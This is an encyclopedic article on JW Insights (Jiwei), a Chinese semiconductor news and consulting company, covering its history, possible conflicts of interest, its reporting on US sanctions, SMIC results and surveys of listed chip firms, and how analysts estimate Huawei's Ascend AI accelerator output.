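# JW Insights (Jiwei): the Chinese semiconductor news site and its coverage of chips and sanctions

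## From a personal blog to a news and consulting company

JW Insights is a Chinese company that publishes news about the semiconductor industry and sells consulting, marketing and other services to firms in it. The site's Chinese name is Jiwei (集微网). The English name dates from 2021 and covers both the site and the company. The company says its readers are officials, executives, engineers, institutional investors and stock traders. Outsiders have written little about its history, so most of the dates and nearly all the figures here come from the company, with no known independent confirmation.

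### Lao Yao's blog and the alliances

The business began in 2008 as Laoyaoba, the personal blog of a writer who goes by Lao Yao. JW Insights' *About Us* calls the blog a "self-media account", a Chinese term for a publication that an individual runs without a news organisation. Lao Yao is the only name the company's English pages give for its founder, who was chief executive in early 2021 and chairman by 2023. The copy of *About Us* on the company's main English site has empty quotation marks where "Laoyaoba" should appear, but links in a weekly digest from May 2023 still led to Laoyaoba addresses (JW Insights, 2023).

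In a profile from early 2021, JW Insights attributed its early growth to the boom in Chinese mobile phones around 2010, which created demand for more and better chips. In 2011, Lao Yao used the site's readership to found the Mobile China Alliance, a body for phone makers and their suppliers. The alliance turned to patents in 2021 and counts its annual meetings from that year. Li's *IP and legal affairs officers of major Chinese technology companies* describes the second meeting, held in the port city of Xiamen, where Lao Yao presided as chairman of both the alliance and JW Insights. The guests included the head of Huawei's intellectual property department and representatives of Xiaomi, OPPO, Vivo, Honor, ZTE and the battery maker CATL. Lao Yao told them the alliance would recruit more members, continue to liaise between industry and government, and regularly assess its members' supply-chain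 risks.

Government money widened the audience beyond phones. Beijing made chip development a national priority from 2014, and in 2017, with investment at a new high, the company set up a second alliance, the China Semiconductor Investment Alliance, which meets every year in Beijing. Its abbreviation, CSIA, can confuse foreign readers because the industry's official trade body, the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has the same one. A JW Insights chart credited only to "CSIA" could mean either.

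The company launched an app in 2018, had expanded into six lines of business by 2020, and took its English name in 2021. It is registered in Xiamen and has listed other offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Nanjing, with representatives in Qingdao, Changsha and Chengdu.

The early-2021 profile also gives the company's fullest figures. It had over 120 staff, close to 50 of them editorial. In 2020 it published 30,593 news stories and articles, 74% of them original, which drew two billion impressions (the number of times an item appeared on someone's screen). That is about 84 items a day. It is also roughly 450 original pieces a year for each editorial employee, or more than one every day of the year, so most of them must be short. The company did not define "original". The footer that marks an item as original work appears under an announcement of the company's own new committee, so the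 74% may well include notices about itself.

JW Insights sought standing abroad through that committee. On 7 and 8 April 2023 it held a semiconductor strategy summit in Macau with international speakers, where representatives of analysis firms voted on the members of an "IC 50 Committee" (IC stands for integrated circuit, a chip). *JW Insights sets up the IC 50 Committee* (Chen, 2023) announced the result on 28 April. Lao Yao became chairman, and Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research became vice-chairman. Despite its name, the committee started with 16 members. They included S&P Global; Yole Group, a French chip-market researcher that had yet to name a representative; and Douglas Fuller, a professor at Copenhagen Business School. The committee's stated aims were to increase business exchange across the industry and help foreign chip companies navigate the Chinese market.

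The company was still operating in late November 2026. A notice from its account on the portal NetEase (网易), *集微咨询发布《AI产业系列报告之PIC光子集成平台（2026）》* (2026), offers a new report for sale through the company's website and app. The company's current headcount and the size of any shareholder's stake are unclear, and there is no confirmed plan to list on a stock exchange.

### Sanctions, SMIC and Huawei

In the 2021 profile, JW Insights also attributed its growth to US sanctions under the first Trump administration. It said the sanctions convinced everyone from top executives to average engineers that China had to make more of its own chips. At the time, China imported over 80% of the semiconductors it needed.

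The sanctions work mainly through export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. One of the main tools is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

Huawei makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs its own chips, including the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend AI accelerators, which are built to train or run AI models. SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, is China's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The process node is the usual measure of how advanced a foundry is, and the one the controls target. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser chips.

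Huawei and SMIC became publicly linked in late summer 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. A Taipei Times (2023) editorial said SMIC was generally believed to have made it on a 7-nanometre process. Fortune (2024) noted the following spring that export controls should have made such a chip extremely hard to produce. Some analysts guessed that the manufacturer was stretching older techniques and could not make the chip in volume. After another new Huawei processor appeared in the Pura 70 phone, Fortune cautiously concluded that Chinese chipmakers had either found a solution or become willing to pay more per chip.

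In October 2026, *余承东：华为手机芯片基本摆脱外部依赖，鸿蒙进军全球* (黄, 2026) reported on a media briefing by Yu Chengdong, chairman of Huawei's consumer devices business. Yu dated the return of Huawei's phone-chip production to China to 2023 and said the company had largely freed itself from US technology. But he also said that China's advanced chipmaking capacity still could not keep up with demand, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips draw on the same capacity as its phones. His admission of a shortage is more believable than his claim of independence, because he had every reason to sound confident. Foreign analysts hope to learn things like how large that capacity is, and how Huawei divides it between phones and AI, from a trade site close to these companies.

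### The English service

The company's English edition must have started by the first weeks of 2021. The early-2021 profile presented English reporting as one of the company's new services, and it mentions a patent ranking from 16 January and an upcoming anniversary in February. The company's undated *About Us* text says the edition started "earlier this year", which is consistent with this date if the text is also from 2021.

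It was largely a translation and digest operation. A typical item credits a Chinese article and then an English editor. Some items were further removed from the original reporting. JW Insights' *China Daily* (2023), a short item on a metaverse alliance set up by the telecoms operator China Mobile, restates a story that the state-run newspaper China Daily had published the day before, so anyone citing the item for the alliance would be relying on China Daily. The weekly digest from May 2023 opens with the company's own news about a new co-organiser for its analysts' conference and a planned recruitment alliance called "IC Employment 100", before reaching the Chinese commerce minister's complaints to the US commerce secretary about semiconductor policy.

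The edition was still running in early November 2023, with stories on the profits and research spending of 205 listed Chinese chip companies. A list of related items on the English site includes, above those stories, an entry titled "NOTICE" and dated 22 November. The title alone is not evidence that the service was closing, since a notice could also concern a change of address or a holiday schedule. It is unclear whether the English service still publishes. The company still printed "JW Insights" beside its Chinese name in the 2026 notice on 网易, but that text was written in Chinese for Chinese buyers.

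### Who pays, and what they may get

The company lists its businesses as industry consulting, brand marketing, media services, intellectual property consulting, investment and financing, and recruitment. It says its clients are mostly semiconductor investors, Chinese and multinational chip companies, and the operators of government-run industrial parks.

The marketing arm runs promotions and events for clients. The patent business works through an agency, Shenzhen Jade IPR Service, and the investment side advises on mergers and introduces entrepreneurs to investors. The company also sells research reports and compiles surveys, including some on pay and staffing in the chip industry.

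The report on offer in November 2026 covers photonic chips, which move data as light. Much of its market data comes from other research firms, including Yole Group, one of the first names on the IC 50 Committee. The sales notice forecasts 2031 world sales of about $16.6 billion for silicon photonic chips and about $15 billion for all optical chips. These figures are inconsistent because the notice treats optical chips as the wider category. Someone probably combined two forecasts with different definitions, and a buyer would want to know those definitions before using either figure.

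The larger difficulty is that JW Insights writes about the companies that pay it. Chip companies are clients, and at least one is also an investor. The 2021 profile names two investors, GigaDevice, a Chinese designer of memory chips and microcontrollers, and Huami, a smartwatch maker. Huami was also a guest at the Mobile China Alliance meeting in Xiamen, which JW Insights hosted. The director of JW Insights' intellectual property division opened the meeting by speaking about the importance of high-value patents and how to develop them, and the companies attending might buy JW Insights' help with that work. JW Insights then published an account of the meeting on its own site.

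These ties also bring access that an outside newspaper would struggle to get. One long interview by 集微网 traces the career of the founder of 地芯科技, a radio-frequency chip company in Hangzhou, including a master's degree in Texas and a nine-hour job interview with eight examiners at Black Sand, an American start-up that Qualcomm later bought. A JW Insights profile of Yin Botao, a partner at the chip investment firm 元禾璞华, describes a failed internet-telephony venture backed by 500,000 yuan of angel money and lists some twenty of the investor's later deals. Such details are useful to anyone mapping who worked where and who funded whom in the Chinese chip industry.

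The interview is also very warm. The interviewer presents the Hangzhou company as a leader in the effort to catch up with the American chipmaker Analog Devices, and sets out to learn how the city raises future technology giants. This flatters both the founder and the local government, and JW Insights has chip companies and government park operators among its clients. Yin is an investor, and JW Insights names investors first in its list of clients. There is no evidence that anyone paid for either piece, and trade journalists everywhere write friendly profiles without being bribed. Still, JW Insights has a reason to go easy on its clients. This most likely affects what it chooses to cover and how hard it presses. For example, it might not report that a client missed a production target. Its dates, job titles and deals are safer to rely on, because the subjects would complain if they were wrong.

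The 2021 profile published by JW Insights describes the company differently, as "a highly specialized and objective media organization". The description comes from Dai Hui, a former Huawei executive who had joined that week as deputy general manager to build up the consulting business.

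## Reporting on sanctions, SMIC, Huawei and AI chips

JW Insights counted US sanctions on Chinese technology companies among the main news topics it followed in 2020. Its coverage can be partly judged from later articles, published between November 2022 and autumn 2024, most of which are short items in English. They draw on company filings, official lists, other news outlets and the site's own tallies. None relies on an unnamed source or contains information from inside SMIC or Huawei, though longer articles in Chinese may include such material.

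### The sanctions compilation

On 23 November 2022, JW Insights announced a special report on US semiconductor sanctions against China since 2018. *JW Insights is to release a compilation of the US semiconductor export* (Li, 2022) said the report would cover more than 1,000 Chinese companies and individuals sanctioned by several US departments.

The lists it would draw on have very different consequences. The Commerce Department keeps three that restrict exports: the Entity List, the Military End User List and the Unverified List, which names foreign firms that American officials have been unable to check. The Treasury freezes the assets of those on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, but only bars Americans from investing in the companies on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies had few direct legal effects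 in 2022, though being on it could scare off business partners.

The figure of 1,000 covers more than chip companies, because Li included advanced materials and advanced manufacturing among the fields affected. Li also did not explain whether a company on several lists counts once. SMIC, for example, is on both the Entity List and the Treasury's investment list.

Li presented the compilation as a reference for Chinese companies drawing up compliance plans. Even companies that aren't on any list need such plans, because US export law still applies to American goods after they leave the country. A Chinese distributor that passes American equipment to a listed customer without a licence can break the law and may end up on a list itself. The US government publishes all these lists for free, but JW Insights could bring them together in Chinese and explain them.

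The company planned to release the report on 17 December 2022 at the annual meeting of its China Semiconductor Investment Alliance. The release is unconfirmed, so the report's quality is unknown.

By then a list of names was also a less complete guide, because on 7 October 2022 the US had introduced controls that depend on what a factory makes as well as who owns it. As CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains, exporters needed a licence for items going to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 16–14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past certain thresholds. An unlisted factory could therefore lose access to American tools. Li's announcement mentions advanced computing as a field under sanctions but does not discuss these rules, which were less than seven weeks old.

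### Gaps in the record

Short searches found no JW Insights article on the October 2022 rules themselves, Huawei's Mate 60 phone in 2023, or the US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that last rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The site publishes so much each day that it very probably covered all three, and its archive may be hard to search from outside China. It is also unknown how the site covered the US rules of December 2024 and China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026.

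The weekly digest from May 2023 gives some idea of how the English edition handled trade politics. China's internet regulator had just barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products of the American memory maker Micron, and JW Insights ran a headline saying that Chinese memory companies might benefit. Another headline carried a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the chip war could do "enormous damage" to American technology. These are fair subjects for a trade site, whose readers would want to know who stood to gain from a ban, but that week's headlines did not include the American case for the controls.

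Much of the digest was also second-hand. Nine of its 24 headlines name another organisation as the source, including Reuters, the Financial Times, the state news agency Xinhua and two market research firms. The true share is probably higher, since the headline with Huang's remark about enormous damage does not mention that he was speaking to the Financial Times.

### SMIC's results, compared with other coverage

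SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2023 allow a closer check, because several outlets covered them. Kate Yuan (2023) summarised them for JW Insights on 10 November, one day after SMIC published its report. Revenue was $1.62 billion, up 3.9% from the previous quarter. Net profit fell by more than 78%, to 678 million yuan, which SMIC attributed to poor wafer sales and lower use of its factories. (Wafers are the silicon discs on which chips are made.)

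The article is most useful on production. SMIC's monthly capacity had grown from 754,250 wafers to 795,750 in one quarter, but the company was using only 77.1% of it. SMIC had also raised its quarterly spending on plant and equipment to $2.13 billion and expected to spend about $7.5 billion over the year. Yuan reported these figures but did not ask why SMIC was adding capacity when almost a quarter of what it had stood idle.

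Two details are wrong or misleading. Yuan described the capacity as 8-inch wafers, but SMIC's figure is in 8-inch *equivalents*, which include its 12-inch wafers, each counted as 2.25 wafers because it has 2.25 times the area. A reader could take the number for SMIC's 8-inch factories alone, though 12-inch wafers brought in 74% of its revenue. The regional shares of revenue add up to 104.4%: 84.0% for China, 17.6% for the US and 2.8% for Eurasia. The US and Eurasia figures are probably from the previous quarter. China's share that quarter would then have been 79.6%, which fits Yuan's statement that it had risen.

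Bloomberg reported the same revenue much more gloomily. According to Asia Business Daily's *China's Largest Semiconductor Company SMIC Reports 80% Plunge in Q3 Net Profit*, Bloomberg compared the quarter with the same one a year earlier and found a 15% fall. It also said SMIC had missed the market's expectation of $1.64 billion, and linked the poor results to weak phone sales and tighter US restrictions. Both comparisons are correct, but Yuan left out the year-on-year fall for the quarter, the missed expectation and the restrictions. The only fall in revenue Yuan mentioned was 12.4% over nine months.

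The profit figures differ between outlets too. Caixin Global (2023), part of a Chinese business news group, reported a nine-month profit of 4.8 billion yuan, down 58.7%, while Yuan reported 3.7 billion, down 61%. The two agree on revenue, so the most likely explanation is that Caixin Global used SMIC's total profit and Yuan used only the part belonging to SMIC's own shareholders. The rest goes to outside investors in some SMIC factories. Both figures may be correct, but anyone compiling SMIC's profits over time from press reports could easily mix the two measures.

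The article may also not all be JW Insights' own work. Its sentences on quarterly profit closely match the phrasing and dollar conversion in *SMIC's Shares Slip After Chinese Chipmaker Reports 78% Drop in Third-Quarter Profit* (Xu, 2023), which the Chinese financial news service Yicai published the same day. Yuan did not mention Yicai, and both may have worked from a third text. A week later, 集微网 did credit Yicai for its English report on Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, whose quarterly profit had fallen by 86%.

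Yuan reported without comment SMIC's forecast that fourth-quarter revenue would grow by 1–3% and that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be 16–18%. SMIC's *中芯国际截至 2023年 12月 31日止三个月未经审核业绩公布* (2024) shows that revenue grew by 3.6%, slightly more than forecast, and that the margin was 16.4%, near the bottom of the range.

Yuan's article does not mention Huawei. Some weeks earlier TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, had found evidence of SMIC's 7-nanometre process in the Mate 60 Pro. Asia Business Daily mentioned the popularity of Huawei phones with SMIC chips in its subheading. Yuan reported that smartphones made up 25.9% of SMIC's revenue, but not how much of that came from Huawei, and gave no figures separating 7-nanometre production from older processes. SMIC had good reason to avoid mentioning Huawei in its own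 report, since Huawei is on the Entity List. An article that only summarises the report will also omit Huawei, whether or not the writer meant to protect anyone.

### The surveys of listed companies

JW Insights also bases surveys on company filings. Li (2023) reported on 7 November that profits in the first three quarters of 2023 had fallen from a year earlier at 139 of 205 (67.8%) Chinese semiconductor companies with A-shares, which trade in yuan on the mainland exchanges. The site took the figures from reports published by 31 October.

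This is good evidence that the downturn was widespread, although 156 of the 205 companies still made a profit. The count doesn't distinguish small declines from large ones. Li reported that profit fell by more than 100% at 40 companies, which means that any of them that had been profitable slipped into loss. Profit at Centec, which designs network chips, rose by 5,429%, a figure that mostly reflects how little it had earned the year before. Together the profitable companies earned 41.7 billion yuan and the others lost 9.7 billion, but Li gave no matching totals for 2022, so the survey cannot show how far the industry's profits fell.

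SMIC is missing from the 2023 survey's ranking because it reported on 9 November, after the cut-off. Its nine-month revenue of 33.1 billion yuan would have put it among the largest companies. Hua Hong, which reported on 15 November, is missing too. This happens regularly. In 2025, the Shanghai exchange again expected SMIC's third-quarter report only in November, according to *33 Unprofitable Enterprises in STAR Market Growth Tier Narrow Losses* (Huang, 2025). Adding SMIC to the 2023 survey would raise total revenue by about 6% but barely change the headline figure, from 67.8% to 68.0%. JW Insights' half-year survey did include SMIC, China's largest foundry, so the two surveys cover different sets of companies.

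Huawei never appears in these surveys, because it is not listed on any exchange. Some of the companies included are only loosely in the chip business. Wingtech, which ranked first with revenue of 44.4 billion yuan, was then largely a contract manufacturer of phones. Truchum processes copper, CECport distributes components, and Ninestar is best known for printers. *R&D expenses of 205 listed Chinese semiconductor companies total RMB52.6 billion* (Li, 2023) covers the same 205 companies and reports that their research spending was 9.4% of revenue. Assemblers and distributors probably bring that figure well below what a typical chip designer spends.

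The list of companies also changes from one survey to the next:

| Survey | Companies | Main finding | Total revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (2022), first three quarters of 2022 | 160 | Profit fell at 82 (51%) | 464.7 |
| Li, first half of 2023 | 180 | Profit fell at 118 (66%) | 340.4 |
| Li, first three quarters of 2023 | 205 | Profit fell at 139 (68%) | 559.0 |
| JW Insights (2024), first three quarters of 2024 | 218 | Revenue rose at 158 (72%) | 514.5 |

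The totals can mislead because the surveys cover different companies. Total revenue rose by 20% between 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 survey included 45 more companies than the 2022 one, and revenue fell at slightly more than half of the companies in it. In 2024 the total fell by 8%, although revenue rose at almost three-quarters of the companies. Four of the six largest companies in 2023, including Wingtech and Truchum, are missing from the 2024 list of companies with revenue above 10 billion yuan. JW Insights had probably stopped counting them, since their combined 2023 revenue of more than 104 billion yuan is very unlikely to have disappeared. The site called the 2024 tally incomplete (不完全统计). It also made a small error in two of the percentages, calculating them from 208 companies instead of 218.

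Yicai counted 151 companies for the first three quarters of 2022, nine fewer than JW Insights. *Chinese Semiconductor Firms' Fortunes Diverge as Electronics Sector Stalls, NEVs Drive Growth* (Wei, 2022) reported that profit *growth* had slowed at just over half of them. That is a much milder problem than the falling profit JW Insights reported, and the nine extra companies do not explain the difference. One of the two outlets may have worded its finding imprecisely.

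None of this isolates the effect of sanctions. In the 2022 survey, Li blamed weak demand for consumer electronics, record stocks of unsold chips and price competition. The October 2022 rules could not have contributed, because the survey period ended a week before they appeared. Li gave no cause in the 2023 survey.

In the 2023 survey, Naura and AMEC, which make machines for chip factories, were among the nine companies with profits above 1 billion yuan. Revenue grew by 128% at Skyverse, which makes inspection equipment, and by 50% to 100% at Piotech and Hwatsing, which make deposition and polishing machines. Export controls had given Chinese factories a strong reason to buy such machines from domestic suppliers, so these companies may well have benefited from the controls, though Li did not make that connection.

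JW Insights sometimes went beyond tallies. In an analysis dated 30 November 2022, Kate Yuan found that inventory turnover at 175 listed companies had fallen by an average of 23% from a year earlier. Inventory turnover is the number of times a company sells through its inventory in a given period, and the figure is a useful early sign of price cuts. Yuan also interviewed Mi Lei, a founding partner of the technology investment firm Casstar, about overvalued start-ups. The interview is original reporting, but an investor has a financial interest in how start-ups are valued, and some of JW Insights' clients are investors.

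### AI chips

Coverage of AI chips is the thinnest part of the record. A search found no JW Insights articles on Huawei's Ascend accelerators or on Cambricon, a Shanghai-listed designer of AI chips, but the search was too brief to suggest that the site neglects them. The May 2023 digest has one relevant headline, about a JW Insights report that Nvidia and Chinese suppliers were winning business as the AI boom drove up the price of GPUs, the type of processor most used for AI.

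In its 2024 survey, JW Insights gave the nine-month revenue of Hygon, which designs server processors and AI accelerators, as 6.14 billion yuan. The figure comes from Hygon's own accounts and should be reliable, but it does not separate the two product lines or show how many chips were sold. Cambricon is not among the 21 companies that the survey names as having revenue above 5 billion yuan.

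## How Western analysts can use the site to estimate China's chip output

A search of only a handful of works found no Western report that cites JW Insights on Chinese chip output. Other analysts may well use the site, but there is no basis for calling it a common source.

### What analysts cite instead

Some of these works cite the Chinese press but not JW Insights. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) cites another Chinese semiconductor news site, dramx.com, in five endnotes, on topics such as lithography patents and chip-design software. *China Trends #24* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) is meant to explain Chinese policy from Chinese-language sources. Šebok's chapter on export controls cites the news site Guancha, the Communist Party's People's Daily and Yicai, among others.

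English-language trade news also picks up Chinese-language reports from outlets other than JW Insights. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) relied on the Chinese outlet mydrivers for its description of a coming Huawei accelerator, and on Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, for doubts about whether SMIC could make the chip.

Analysts tend to get the most sensitive numbers by asking people. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, a long survey by the technology analyst Paul Triolo published in American Affairs in November 2024, has 90 notes. None cites JW Insights, and 19 refer to private conversations with officials, companies and industry observers. One of those 19 notes is the only support for Triolo's estimate of how many of Huawei's AI chips work.

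### From wafers to accelerators

Huawei does not publish a count of the AI accelerators it makes, so analysts work forward from the factory. They begin with wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a factory begins to process. Each wafer holds many dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips, and the yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins one or more working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Some packages fail too. The calculation is:

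*accelerators per month = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield*

HBM supply then caps the result. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* uses the same main inputs, SMIC's wafer capacity and die yield, to estimate how much AI computing power China can produce.

Suppose, for illustration, that SMIC allocates 10,000 wafers a month to Huawei's Ascend 910C. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 800,000 dies. If 20% of them work, 160,000 are left, enough for 80,000 accelerators with two dies each. If a quarter of those fail in packaging, Huawei gets 60,000 accelerators a month. If 40% of the dies work instead, it gets 120,000.

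The die counts are fairly certain. According to a 2026 study of Huawei's production by the research group Epoch AI, the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A 12-inch wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but only about 80 fit after a standard correction for waste around the edge. The yields are much less certain. Triolo wrote in American Affairs that some reporting put the yield of an earlier model, the Ascend 910B, at 20% in the summer of 2024, and that it had probably improved to around 40% by October. The 10,000 wafers and the 75% packaging yield are assumptions.

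Triolo added that the better yield would double Ascend capacity to roughly a million a year. Huawei would not need much of SMIC's capacity to reach that figure. At the example's packaging yield, a million 910Bs, with one die each, would need about 3,500 wafers a month, and a million 910Cs about 7,000.

Memory is a tighter limit. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that 13 million stacks of HBM would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks in 2026. The factory in the example would use those up in about two months at 120,000 accelerators a month, or four months at 60,000. If Huawei had no other memory, the year's total would be about 250,000 either way, so knowing SMIC's true yield would not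 improve an analyst's estimate of the year's output.

The inputs also change with each chip generation. Huawei's 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. About 143 of these smaller dies fit on a wafer. In the simplest yield model, where defects fall at random, a process that yields 20% on the larger die would yield about 38% on the smaller one, and each wafer would supply more than three times as many accelerators. An analyst still using 80 dies per wafer would badly underestimate the factory's potential output. The real gain may be smaller, because the 950 also uses a newer SMIC process called N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that a Huawei phone processor uses this process but predicts low yields on large AI chips.

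### Where a trade site helps

JW Insights is most useful for estimating capacity, because trade sites routinely cover factory openings, equipment orders and company results. This news can also appear well before the finished chips. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it, and a factory has to install its tools before it can start any wafers.

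A company's total capacity is a poor guide to its advanced capacity. Evertiq (2024), an electronics news site, relayed an analyst's figure of 805,500 wafers a month for SMIC's total capacity in late 2023, slightly above the figure JW Insights reported for the previous quarter. SMIC counts in 8-inch equivalents. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity two years later at 45,000 12-inch wafers a month, which is about 101,000 8-inch equivalents, or an eighth of the 2023 total. Growth in the total could come entirely from older processes.

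Equipment orders can mislead too. *DeepSeek* (Allen 2025), written testimony to a US House committee, describes how SMIC got around a shortage of American tools. According to unnamed industry sources, SMIC already had enough Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced plants, but it lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such equipment legally after telling the sellers they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. They left some of it idle, and SMIC acquired what it needed in a deal completed in early 2025. Readers of a trade site that had accurately reported the original deliveries would have attributed the capacity to the wrong factory.

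JW Insights could be more useful for the related problem of working out who owns a factory. Hmaidi counted five chip factories that Huawei was building or supporting under other companies' names. The site's profiles of founders and investors might help connect such a factory to Huawei.

The most valuable local reporting in 2026 is probably about memory, because memory limits output. Epoch AI's model relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Reports that CXMT is installing memory-stacking equipment, or is late in doing so, would help analysts check that forecast. News from the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu would also help, because Patel and colleagues say both are building capacity to stack memory.

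JW Insights has little reason to publish yields or how SMIC divides its wafers among customers, because both are commercial secrets and the site has chip companies among its clients. Information that does get out tends to come from insiders. In November 2025, for example, the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes cited people familiar with the matter in a report that a shortage of high-end chips was pushing Beijing to step in. The report's headline was about SMIC capacity going to Huawei.

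The share of SMIC's advanced capacity that goes to Ascend may be the largest unknown. Allen pointed out that Ascend competes with Huawei's phone, laptop and telecoms chips. SMIC also has other customers. Patel and colleagues thought a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reported a SemiAnalysis scenario in which Ascend gets half.

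Analysts can use the formula to check that scenario. Tom's Hardware said it would give Huawei over five million working dies in the fourth quarter of 2026, even with a yield below 50%. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Half of those wafers, at 80 dies each, would make 7.2 million dies in a quarter, so about 70% would have to work to reach five million. Either the scenario used different inputs or it was misreported.

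### Why the published estimates differ

Sources disagree even on the starting figure, the number of advanced wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that gave a much lower number than SemiAnalysis or Allen did.

| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 wafers a month |
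| Allen | SMIC's expected 7 nm capacity, end of 2025 | 50,000 wafers a month |
| Nikkei, in TrendForce | China's output at 7 nm and potentially 5 nm performance levels, early 2026 | Under 20,000 wafers |

SemiAnalysis estimated how much one company could make, while Nikkei reported how much the whole country was making. TrendForce's summary doesn't give the period for Nikkei's figure, but Nikkei almost certainly meant wafers per month, the industry's usual unit.

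The difference in definition doesn't explain the gap very well, because a national figure ought to be at least as large as SMIC's share of it. If both numbers are right, SMIC was using less than half of its advanced capacity at a time when China was short of advanced chips. That could happen for a few months if SMIC had only just installed the tools and was still getting them to work. Otherwise, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Allen's figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it was SMIC's own expectation, reported months in advance.

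Nikkei's sources said China was aiming for a fivefold increase, to 100,000 wafers, within one to two years. DigiTimes reported the same increase on the same day, also citing people familiar with the matter. The two reports may well rely on the same people, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

Estimates of finished accelerators vary even more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several for 2025. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000.

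McGuire, however, wrote that SemiAnalysis had estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, and that 800,000 was double the highest public estimate. SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months before the events McGuire was writing about. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and covered only accelerators using CXMT's memory. McGuire probably attached that figure to the wrong year. The mistake would lead a reader to think that the experts roughly agreed.

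Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in what people count. Patel and colleagues included accelerators with dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which produced more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei in violation of export controls. At the example's packaging yield, that is enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs without any SMIC wafers. Counting only Chinese-made dies would therefore give a much lower total, and inferring SMIC's output from Huawei's sales would give a figure that is much too high.

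Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, of which only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower, more readily available memory. The remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis had expected output to fall in 2026 without smuggling, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei built a chip around it anyway, for the part of running a model that needs less memory bandwidth. The HBM shortage therefore limited output of one kind of accelerator more than total output.

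Epoch AI's total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. It is less independent of SemiAnalysis, because it uses SemiAnalysis's memory forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei would be far behind Nvidia even if the wafer count were off by a large amount.

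Chinese press reports have sometimes been accurate about these totals. Asia Times noted in 2024 that Chinese media expected Huawei to make 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated 507,000 Ascends of all types, most of them 910Bs. It is unknown whether JW Insights was one of those outlets. The total was a poor guide to SMIC's output, since SemiAnalysis thinks it would have been much lower without the dies from TSMC.

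### Secrecy and cross-checking

Export controls have made local sources more valuable but also given them reasons to keep quiet. As Hmaidi argues, a company that shows off its progress may attract new sanctions. Huawei barely mentioned its Mate 60 phone at a product event weeks after releasing it. Triolo sees a precedent in supercomputing, where China stopped announcing new systems after the US imposed controls in 2015.

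On 17 May 2024 the China Semiconductor Industry Association issued a proposal on respecting and protecting trade secrets. Triolo described it in American Affairs as an "ominous warning" to insiders not to give technical information to the media or outside consultants. JW Insights is both a news outlet and a consultancy. Its Chinese contacts may trust it more than they would a foreign firm, but an engineer who took the warning seriously would have to be careful when talking to either company.

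Teardowns are a way around this, because anyone who can buy a device can open it. China reportedly put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list in October 2025, which can bar Chinese companies from dealing with a foreign firm, but TechInsights was still publishing teardown results the following March. A teardown can show how a company made a chip, but not how many defective chips it discarded.

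Secrecy also skews what gets published. Duchâtel, introducing China Trends #24, suggests that Chinese doubts about industrial policy are meant to stay hidden from foreigners. If so, a run of confident articles in the Chinese press is weak evidence that things are going well, and an admission of trouble deserves more weight.

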